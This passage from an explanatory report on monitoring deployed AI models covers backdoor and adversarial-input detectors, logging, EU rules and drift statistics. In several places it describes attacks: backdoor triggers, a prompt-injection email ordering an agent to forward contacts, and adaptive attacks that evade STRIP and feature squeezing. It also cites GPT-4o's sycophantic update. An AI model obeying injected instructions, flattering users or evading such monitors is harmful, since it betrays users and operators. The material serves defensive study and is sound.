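The floor differs so much between models and tasks that operators have to measure their own. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a medical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients and compared six yes-or-no decisions. Pairs of runs disagreed 8.7% of the time overall, but 2.2% of the time on whether to send a patient to intensive care and 17.9% on whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. The overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated disagreement in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own machines. Runs of a hosted model still disagreed, as expected from the rounding differences described earlier.

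An average flip rate can also hide large differences between tasks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language models repeatedly choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks at temperature 1. Both models had a mean flip rate near 14%, but their choices never changed on many tasks and were close to random on a few. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested models as judges at temperature 0 and found flip rates ranging from 0.13% for the most consistent model to between 5% and 10% for the least consistent.

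A single repeat isn't enough to estimate the floor reliably. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), three restarts of an unchanged serving setup differed pairwise on 0.74% to 1.83% of the test items. One restart then failed a comparison with the other two, a false alarm that occurred because the estimated floor happened to be too low. The paper recommends at least three reference runs.

### How much do wording and format matter?

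Older studies found that trivial changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them. One study of 20 models and 39 tasks found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest. Another found that the scores of Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, differed by 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts.

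Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats. Conventional scoring of multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model gives to the options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to about half a point.

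The criticism seems right about average scores. But people also marked the answers to 300 questions for the paper, and only 73% of the questions got the same mark, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. Individual answers can change between right and wrong while the average barely moves, because some changes correct a mistake and others introduce one.

Rigid scoring may also suit some operators. If an operator's software accepts only the letter "B" and the model writes "the second option", the software fails even though a human reader would see the same answer. Such an operator should track meaning and format as separate behaviour scores.

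Newer measurements are mixed, even after allowing for noise. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions and comparing the results with repeating the questions unchanged. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often after reordering than after repetition. In *From Canonical to Complex* (2025), 17 versions of a prompt for undergraduate thermodynamics questions gave average accuracies from 36% to 54%. Each average had a random error of about 3 points, so chance alone would typically have produced a range of about 10 points rather than 18. However, some of the prompts asked for different styles of reasoning, which is a bigger change than a paraphrase.

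Specialised models can be much less consistent. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested medical models that answer questions about images. Their answers flipped between paraphrases of the same question 15.6% of the time on one set of chest X-rays and 42.4% of the time in another test. Rewriting every question into a fixed template before giving it to the model cut the 15.6% rate by about a fifth.

An untouched model may have a high flip rate, so a high rate alone doesn't show that someone has tampered with the model. The rate is suspicious only when it is well outside the normal range for that model and that kind of change to the input.

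### Predictions that hardly move

A model can also be too consistent, as Grok's uniform replies about South Africa showed. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used excessive consistency to detect backdoors in image classifiers.

The trigger, the pattern that activates a backdoor, might be a sticker that makes the classifier give whatever label the attacker chose. Attackers usually want the trigger to work on any image. But a trigger that overrides any image will also tend to override a badly distorted one, and STRIP tests for this as follows:

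1. Make N copies of the incoming image.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean image, picked at random from a set that the operator keeps.
3. Run the classifier on each blend and compute the entropy of its prediction, H = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i, where y_i is the probability of class i.
4. Average the N entropies, and flag the original image if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how divided a prediction is. It is 0 bits if one class has all the probability and 1 bit if two classes have half each. Suppose a classifier distinguishes three types of road sign, and an attacker has trained it to label any sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. The table shows invented predictions for a stop sign, with the probabilities in the order stop, yield, speed limit.

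| Blended with | Clean stop sign | Entropy | Stop sign with sticker | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yield sign | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 0.01, 0, 0.99 | 0.08 |
| A speed limit sign | 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 0.81 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| A faded yield sign | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.01, 0, 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 1.10 | | 0.05 |

The operator can set the threshold without having seen a trigger. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, on small colour photographs, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a normal distribution, 1% of clean images fall below 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27 (the paper gives 0.28). With a threshold of 0.28, STRIP would pass the clean stop sign and flag the one with the sticker.

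The researchers tested five combinations of image set and trigger, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a small square in the corner, but caught every triggered image in the other four combinations. They used 100 blends per image, though ten were enough for traffic signs. With ten blends, the check took about 6 milliseconds, while classification took under 5.

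Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a burden in deployment. If a system handles 100,000 images a day and ten contain a trigger, STRIP would flag about 1,000 clean images along with those ten.

The score measures how uncertain each prediction is, not whether the labels agree. If a clean image's blends got confident but different labels, its average entropy would be close to zero and STRIP would flag it. This may be why the method did worst on handwritten digits, where the entropy of clean images averaged only about 0.2 bits.

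STRIP has a larger weakness against triggers that work only on certain kinds of image. Gao and colleagues built a model whose trigger made it classify animals, cars and planes as horses but mostly did not affect ships and trucks. Triggered images still generally had lower entropies than clean ones, but an operator without examples of the trigger would not know what entropy threshold to set. The researchers concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers.

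### Predictions that move too much

An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a model misclassify it. Here the attacker tampers with the input and leaves the model alone. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, detect such inputs by simplifying them slightly, for example by reducing the number of colours in an image or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and checking whether the prediction changes. Their score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

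score = Σ |g_i(x) − g_i(x′)|

where x is the image, x′ is the simplified version and g_i is the probability of class i. The score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose a classifier gives an ordinary photograph of a cat 95% for "cat" and 5% for "dog", and the simplified version 90% and 10%. The score is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. If an attacker has altered the photograph so that the classifier gives 5% for "cat" and 95% for "dog", and simplifying it restores "cat" to 85%, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

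The full detector simplifies each image in two or three ways and takes the highest score. Xu and colleagues set thresholds so that no more than 5% of the legitimate images in a training set scored above them, then tested up to eleven kinds of attack per image set.

| Images | Successful attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98% | 4% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 85% | 5% |
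| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 86% | 8% |

The detector performed far below its average in some cases. On the small photographs, it caught only 21% of successful examples from the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack makes changes too large for mild simplification to undo.

STRIP and feature squeezing use opposite warning signs because they change the input in different ways. STRIP blends images, which destroys much of their content, so the prediction should change. If it doesn't, it probably depends on something other than the content, such as a trigger. Feature squeezing simplifies an image but keeps its content, so a prediction that changes probably depended on fine details that no person would notice. Either method may miss what the other detects. For instance, a large sticker would probably survive a reduction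 in colours, so the prediction would stay the same and feature squeezing would not flag the image.

### Text and tools

Gao and colleagues suggested that STRIP could work on text if the operator replaced random words instead of blending images, since the trigger would usually survive. Detection for text classifiers developed roughly this way. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes a detector called BBCaL, which rewrites an input step by step and checks how consistent the label remains. Another detector, ONION, deletes words that look out of place, in case one is a trigger. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), ONION reduced the success of five attacks on older language models by more than 40% on average and lowered accuracy on clean text by about 1%.

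Chatbots are harder to check this way. Their answers don't come from a short list of labels, so it isn't obvious when two answers count as the same. Each extra answer also takes time and money. With ten altered copies of every request, an operator would have to generate eleven answers to deliver one. *STAR* (2026), which proposes a detector for backdoors in a model's reasoning, argues that repeated queries of this kind are too slow and expensive for live services.

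One solution is to get the evidence from a single answer. *ConfGuard* (2025) monitors the model's confidence in each token during generation and looks for "sequence lock", a pattern in which a planted output appears with unusually high and steady confidence. STRIP similarly looks for predictions that are too certain, but ConfGuard adds almost no delay. However, it requires token probabilities, which many hosted services don't return.

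*MELON* (2025) applies the idea to agents and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that an agent reads. It runs the agent a second time on the same material, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. If a tool call from the original run closely resembles one from the second run, MELON treats it as an attack. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains a hidden order to forward the contact list. If the agent tries to forward the list in both runs, the email must have caused it, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

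The neutral task matters because an agent with no task might repeat the tool calls it sees in the material. MELON could still raise a false alarm when a user legitimately asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, because the agent might follow the list in both runs.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* instead asks a classifier to explain its label and tests whether the explanation is based on the input. If a trigger caused the label, the explanation may have little to do with the text.

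### Attackers who know the defence

The detection rates above come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Gao and colleagues also tried to defeat STRIP by training a backdoored classifier to give triggered and clean images similar entropies. The backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. They argued that the operator could catch this model by testing clean images, because their entropies were now more than 3 bits, compared with the usual 1.1 or so. But *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) altered a working model while keeping the entropies of both clean and triggered images close to their original values, so testing clean images would reveal little.

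Feature squeezing had a similar history. Xu and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the detector could often beat it on handwritten digits if allowed to change the image without limit, but almost never within the limit researchers commonly use. They suggested varying the simplification at random so that the attacker couldn't prepare for it. This cut the success of the unlimited attack from 68% to 17%, though an attacker who prepared for several settings at once raised it to about 47%, often with visibly strange images. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger versions of existing attacks got past the detector with very little visible distortion.

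*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, also bypass language models' protections against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Any test for backdoors also has theoretical limits. Operators can still make an attacker's work harder by keeping their thresholds and clean samples private and randomising the perturbations. They should also store flagged inputs, because a trigger that appears in several of them is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than one low score.

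## What should be logged, and who requires it?

An operator can't record a baseline after something has gone wrong, so it has to choose what to log before it knows what will fail.

### What to record for each request

A useful record includes the request, the answer, and every part of the serving stack that could have affected the answer. Each field in the table provides information that the other fields don't.

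| Field | A question the operator can't answer without it |
|---|---|
| Input, or its category | Did users start asking more medical questions? |
| Output, or behaviour scores | Did the answers get shorter? |
| Time | Did the trouble start before or after Tuesday's release? |
| Hash of the weights | Did every server load the same model? |
| System prompt version | Did someone edit the instructions? |
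| Retrieval version | Was the poisoned page in the document store last week? |
| Sampling settings | Did the answers become more varied because the temperature rose? |
| Filter decisions | Did the model refuse, or did a filter block its answer? |
| Server | Is one faulty machine producing all the bad answers? |
| Region | Does the problem affect only European customers? |
| Route | Which requests went to servers meant for another version? |

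Suppose an operator has ten servers with equal traffic, and the overall refusal rate rises from 2% to 3%. If the log records which server handled each request, the operator may find that nine servers still refuse 2% of requests and one refuses 12%. Without that field, the operator would see only a slight overall rise, which might have come from a change in what users asked.

A hash is a short string computed from a file or text, and changing one character of the original gives a completely different string. The operator should hash the weights when a server loads them, and hash the system prompt as it reaches the model. In July 2025 xAI's code added discarded instructions to Grok's prompt before it reached the model, so the version number of the prompt file could have looked normal. A hash of the assembled instructions would have changed with the faulty update. The operator has to exclude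 text that varies by design from the hash, such as today's date, or the hash will change every day.

### Protecting the log from tampering

An intruder who changes a system prompt may also want to edit the log to hide the change. An append-only log accepts new records but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other agencies from the US and four allied countries, recommends backup storage in which nobody can change log data. This protection works only if the storage administrators can't turn it off.

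Hash-chaining makes tampering visible even if the storage fails to prevent it. The operator computes each hash from the new record r_i and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

A toy hash function might multiply the previous hash by 3, add the new record and keep the remainder after division by 101. Starting from 0, the records 12, 40 and 7 give the hashes 12, 76 and 33. If someone later changes the first record to 13, the hashes become 13, 79 and 42, and anyone who saved the original final hash of 33 can tell that the log has changed. A forger could hide this edit by also changing the second record from 40 to 37, which brings the last two hashes back to 76 and 33. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 make it practically impossible to find a replacement record that restores the original hashes.

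Someone who controls the whole log can still edit a record and recompute the hashes, or delete the most recent records. The operator should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to a place the log's administrators can't reach, such as another company's server. Hourly copies leave at most an hour of records exposed. Chaining also can't prevent a compromised server from writing a false entry, because it protects records only after they are written.

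### Full records, privacy and cost

Most of the fields take up little storage. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, with 8 kilobytes of text per request and half a kilobyte for everything else. The text takes up 8 gigabytes a day and the other fields take up 0.5. Storing logprobs for the 20 most likely tokens at each step of a 500-token answer, at 8 bytes each, takes another 80 kilobytes per request, or 80 gigabytes a day. An operator can reasonably keep the small fields for every request and store less of the text and logprobs.

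The text is also the most sensitive part of a log. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries published in 2023, advise organisations to log inputs in line with privacy law and to treat the logs as sensitive. Removing names doesn't fully protect users' privacy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites research warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user.

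An operator that scores a model's answers straight away and discards the text can't later compute a score it hadn't planned. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. A company in that position can write the test afterwards and apply it to answers from before and after the update, if it has stored them.

Operators can also keep the text of a random sample. If a fault affects 100 requests and the operator keeps 1% of all requests, the chance that the sample contains none of the bad answers is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Keeping every request that a filter or a user flags also helps.

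Operators can also delete text after a fixed period, but a short period can leave them with no earlier text to compare with new text. Anthropic's routing fault began on 5 August 2025 and took weeks to find. By 20 August, an operator that deleted Claude's answers after two weeks would have had none left from before the fault.

Deleting a record breaks a hash chain. To avoid this, the operator can store the text separately and put only a hash in the chain, computed from the text plus a random number. It can later delete the text and the random number without breaking the chain. If the hash were computed from the text alone, someone could guess a short input such as a phone number, hash the guess and check whether it matches.

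### Can operators trust a provider's version labels?

Customers of a hosted model can't hash the weights, so they depend on the provider's labels. Some model names include a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and are supposed to refer to a fixed version. The provider can point an undated name, such as gpt-4o, to a newer version. OpenAI has also returned a finer label called system_fingerprint with each answer, and advised developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the underlying system had changed.

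Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, measured how stable that label is. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names from one US account, 100 requests at a time. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed the seed, the number that initialises a model's random choices. They collected 69,600 labels, 11,600 for each name.

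| Model name | Share of the most common label | Distinct labels |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

If label i has share p_i, two answers picked at random have the same label with probability Σ p_i², which can't exceed the largest share. For the most stable name, two answers from the two months would therefore match at most 18.8% of the time. An operator who raised an alarm whenever today's label differed from one from last month would raise one at least 81.2% of the time, even for that name.

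Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even dated model names don't point to a consistent serving configuration. That seems right if the label tracks the configuration, as OpenAI says, although the company hasn't published exactly what the label means. But the study compared labels, not answers, so it doesn't show that the models' behaviour changed. A new label could reflect a different type of chip or a software update, with the same weights and nearly the same distribution of outputs. Ristea and Mavroudis treat this variation as noise that any behavioural test has to tolerate.

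A model can also change while its name stays the same. GPT-4o kept its name throughout the sycophancy episode. Reports that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors emerged in late December 2025. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

The labels do carry some information. The names gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 labels, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to that version. The May and November 2024 versions shared no labels with any other name. An operator should log whatever labels it receives, because if a behavioural shift appears only in answers with certain labels, there are fewer possible causes to check. This particular label may not be available for long, since OpenAI has deprecated it and left it out of its newer Responses API.

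### Official advice

Most of what governments have published about logging AI systems is advice. The guidelines from the UK National Cyber Security Centre and its partners come closest to describing behavioural monitoring. They advise organisations to measure a system's outputs to detect sudden and gradual changes that affect security, and to distinguish intrusions from natural drift in the data. Because changes to data, models or prompts can alter behaviour, they also recommend treating major updates like new versions.

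Customers of hosted models in particular would benefit from the advice that developers share hashes of their model files as soon as training ends, offer versioned APIs, and provide good audit logs at no extra charge. Contrary to this advice, OpenAI removed system_fingerprint from its newer API, though the label was a poor substitute for a hash.

The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners is more specific about records. It recommends logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts, and monitoring the configuration for unauthorised changes. It also recommends keeping a hash and an encrypted copy of each release in a tamper-proof location. But it excludes organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others, such as a company that rents a hosted model. Neither document calls for logging the region or route of each request, although Anthropic's 2025 routing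 fault shows why the route matters.

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. The European standards body ETSI based its technical specification TS 104 223 on the code. Both say that operators "shall" log system and user actions. In a voluntary code, "shall" means only that an organisation must do this to claim compliance. A customer can still make such requirements binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

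### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary shop's chatbot is in neither group.

The Act uses "provider" for the company that puts a system on the market under its own name and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on a model hosted by another company is therefore the tool's provider. The table summarises the main duties as the EU adopted them in 2024.

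| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs they control, for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployers monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents | Same dates |
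| 72 | Providers collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| 73 | Providers report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the delay is 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems.

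The postponement doesn't list the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so the general date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision, seems to apply to them. They probably have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until then. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

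Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline seems to apply only to systems already on the market, because it appears in the regulation's paragraph about them, though Cooley gives it as the deadline for all high-risk systems meant for public authorities. The exemption gives providers another reason to keep hashes of weights and prompts, since they may have to show that an old system hasn't changed.

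Article 12 requires logging of events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support later monitoring. It prescribes a list of fields, like the one above, only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A provider might therefore comply without logging a hash of the weights.

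Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A behavioural shift alone doesn't qualify, so Thai characters in an English answer wouldn't normally count. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if someone has died, and within two if it disrupts critical infrastructure. They must also tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. Removing prompt lines one by one on the live system might fall under this rule.

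When the same company makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, reports usually go to the EU's AI Office. The EU has given the office the power to order companies it supervises to keep data and documents. Since August 2025, Article 55, which is separate from the high-risk rules, has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the office.

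### Gaps in practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, imposes no duties. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report lists problems, mostly through anonymous remarks and citations. It is good evidence that these problems exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

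Fragmented logging is one obstacle. A single request may pass through a router, a search index, a model server and a filter, each with its own log, and the operator must combine these logs to reconstruct what happened. Rao and colleagues class this as a "barrier", their term for a known obstacle, rather than a "gap", their term for a neglected area. They also cite a warning that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant.

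The gaps they list include a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, which is similar to the EU's reason for postponing its rules. There are also no established baselines or thresholds for deciding when a deviation needs action, so the official texts call for organisations to monitor changes without specifying how large a change should concern them. Workshop participants also didn't know where to report strange model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and saw few incentives to report incidents.

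An operator can reduce the fragmentation by giving each request an identifier that every component of its system logs. The identifier doesn't show what happens inside a hosted model, where only the provider knows which weights, server and route produced each answer. The workshop report notes that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information they need for monitoring, and that privacy promises to business customers can stop them from sharing it.

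## How are abrupt changes found in logs?

Finding an abrupt change in a log requires comparing one stretch of it with another. Suppose a bank runs a classifier that checks 10,000 payments a day for fraud. It normally approves 90%, sends 8% to a human reviewer and rejects 2%. One day it approves 94%, sends 5% for review and rejects 1%. The bank wants to know, preferably within hours, whether the classifier has changed.

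### One day against another

Banks often measure such a difference with the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j)

Here q_j is the share of decisions in category j in the baseline, and p_j is the share now.

| Decision | Baseline share q | New share p | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.002 |
| Review | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| Reject | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
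| Total | | | 0.023 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small one, and anything higher means a substantial one. The PSI here is below 0.1, even though rejections have fallen from 200 a day to 100. If each payment still had a 2% chance of rejection, the daily count would have a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so the fall is about seven standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance.

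The PSI measures the size of a change but not the amount of evidence for it. It would be 0.023 whether the bank had made a hundred decisions or a hundred million. The critical value, which the PSI rarely exceeds by chance alone, falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of categories, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). With three categories and 10,000 decisions a day, the PSI of an unchanged classifier would exceed about 0.0006 on only one day in twenty.

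The PSI is also insensitive to changes in rare outcomes. If a fault turned rejections into approvals and left reviews unchanged, the PSI wouldn't reach 0.1 until rejections had fallen from 200 a day to one. If rejections fell to zero, the logarithm in the formula would make the PSI infinite.

In a large enough sample, significance tests flag changes too small to matter in practice. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a lender whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male, with 100,000 customers in each sample. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, but few lenders would rebuild a model over half a percentage point.

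The bank therefore has to check both whether a change is real and whether it is large enough to matter, and it should do this for each outcome separately. One measure in the same review divides each change by the baseline share. For the fraud classifier, this gives 4% for approvals, 38% for reviews and 50% for rejections, which makes the halving of rejections obvious. The measure can also exaggerate trivial changes in tiny categories, so it works best with a significance test.

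### Hour by hour

If the bank counts rejections daily, it can't raise an alarm until the day is over. It could count them hourly instead, but each count would carry less evidence. With about 417 decisions an hour, it would expect 8.3 rejections an hour before the change and 4.2 after it. An unchanged classifier produces four or fewer in about 8% of hours, or about twice a day, so one low count is only weak evidence of a change and several in a row are stronger evidence.

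*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as the choice of an alarm time. The data follow one distribution until an unknown moment and a different one afterwards, and the monitor should stop soon after that moment but rarely before it. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a classic way to do this, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small deviations until they are too large to ignore. For a fall in hourly rejections x_t, the bank could use

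S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + 6 − x_t)

starting from S_0 = 0, and raise an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. The 6 lies between the normal average of 8.3 and the average of 4.2 that the bank wants to detect. In normal hours the sum therefore tends to fall, and after the change it tends to rise by about 1.8 an hour. The maximum with zero stops a long quiet period from building up a credit that would delay a later alarm. In the invented run below, the change comes after the fourth hour and h is 10.

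| Hour | Rejections | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 4 | 11 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the sixth hour after the change, although no single hour looked remarkable.

The threshold, h, determines how often false alarms occur. In this example the average time between them is at least 2^h hours, so h = 10 gives at least 1,024 hours, or about six weeks. Raising h to 13 gives at least 8,192 hours, or about 11 months, but delays the detection of a real halving by less than two hours. Somebody has to respond to every alarm, which is why *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) argues that operators need to be able to set an acceptable false alarm rate.

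These figures assume steady traffic and independent payments. On a quiet night with 100 decisions an hour, two rejections would be normal, but the formula would add 4 to the sum. The bank can fix this by replacing the 6 with 1.44% of that hour's decisions, which comes to 6 when there are 417. Bursts of fraud, which are harder to allow for, make the hourly counts more variable than the calculation assumes, so false alarms are more frequent than calculated. The bank would also need a second sum to catch rises in rejections.

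CUSUM requires the bank to specify the normal rate and the size of change it wants to detect. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, requires neither. It keeps a window of recent values and compares the averages of the older and newer parts at many split points. If the two averages at any split differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the older part. If nothing changes, the window grows and ADWIN can detect smaller differences. CUSUM usually reacts faster to a change of the size the operator chose, but ADWIN is more convenient for an operator with hundreds of series and no time to tune each one.

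### Turning text into a series

A language model's answers are free text rather than one of three categories, so an operator first has to turn them into numbers. The simplest are behaviour scores such as answer length, whether the model refused, or whether the answer parsed as valid code. A separate classifier can score subtler properties. For example, Perspective API, a tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of readers who would find it toxic. The operator can then monitor hourly average scores with CUSUM, as the bank did with rejections.

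Two sets of answers can have the same average score but different shares of unsafe answers. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares two distributions that both have a mean and standard deviation of 1. If scores below zero are unsafe, the bell-shaped normal distribution puts 16% of answers there (the paper gives roughly 18%). The Poisson distribution, which describes counts and so has no negative values, puts none there. An operator should therefore also track the share of answers beyond a limit, such as a toxicity score above 0.8.

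Behaviour scores detect only what somebody thought to measure. Embeddings are more general. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together, so a change in content or style tends to move the whole cloud of points. Leshin and colleagues compare two clouds with the energy distance:

E = 2 × (average distance between the clouds) − (average distance within the first) − (average distance within the second)

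Suppose half of the old answers sit at 0 on a line and half at 2, and the new answers are split equally between 4 and 6. The average distance between an old and a new answer is 4. The average distance between two random answers from the same group is 1, because they are equally likely to be in the same place or 2 apart. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 4 − 1 − 1 = 6. If the new answers had the same distribution as the old ones, the energy distance would be 2 × 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.

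Embeddings could also have exposed Grok's fixation on South Africa in May 2025, because answers to unrelated posts would suddenly have clustered together. But an embedding alarm gives little information about what changed or whether the change is bad. Somebody has to read the answers or look at behaviour scores to find out.

### When the users change

Both methods can raise an alarm when the mix of prompts has changed but the model hasn't, as with the flu season in the first section. Suppose a model refuses 20% of medical prompts and 2% of all others. If medical prompts rise from 10% to 30% of traffic, overall refusals rise from 3.8% to 7.4%. With a few thousand prompts a day, CUSUM would soon flag this rise, and the PSI would too if its threshold were low enough.

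One remedy is to stratify, which means making the comparison separately within each category. Out of 1,000 new prompts, the model refuses 60 of 300 medical ones and 14 of 700 others. These rates are still 20% and 2%, so nothing has changed within either group. Stratifying also reveals faults that an overall average would dilute. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild fall in quality in one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked each topic separately did. However, each category has less data than the whole, and tracking more categories increases the chance of a false alarm unless the operator raises the threshold for each.

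An operator who wants a single figure can reweight the new prompts to match the old mix. Each medical prompt counts as 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 of a prompt and each other prompt as 0.9/0.7 = 9/7. The refusals then add up to 60/3 + 14 × 9/7 = 38 out of 1,000, which matches the original 3.8%. Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, here about as noisy as one from 840 unweighted prompts. Reweighting doesn't work for a category that wasn't in the baseline, because there is no old share to match.

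Both corrections depend on the categories. If medical users switch from asking about colds to asking about drug doses, refusals can rise within the medical category too. Replaying old prompts avoids this problem by keeping the inputs fixed. The operator takes a random sample of stored prompts, sends them to the model again, and compares the new answers with the old ones. This requires stored text and extra requests, and old prompts may not cover what users ask today.

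Sometimes the operator can remove the nuisance mathematically. For lenders, the nuisance could be a recession that raises defaults among all borrowers. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests only whether the loans that defaulted were the ones the model had rated risky. Suppose one loan has default odds of 1 to 10 and another 3 to 10, and exactly one of them defaults. The chance that the riskier loan defaulted is 3/(1 + 3) = 75%. If the recession doubles both odds, the chance is 6/(2 + 6), which is still 75%.

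### Why looking more often causes false alarms

A p-value is valid for one test on a sample whose size the operator fixed in advance. Monitoring breaks that rule because the operator tests repeatedly and stops at the first alarm. If the bank tests each day's decisions separately at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. If it instead tests all the data collected so far each day, successive tests overlap and the chance grows more slowly, to about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten for normally distributed data. The chance still keeps growing, and an operator who never stops testing will eventually get an alarm even if the model never changes.

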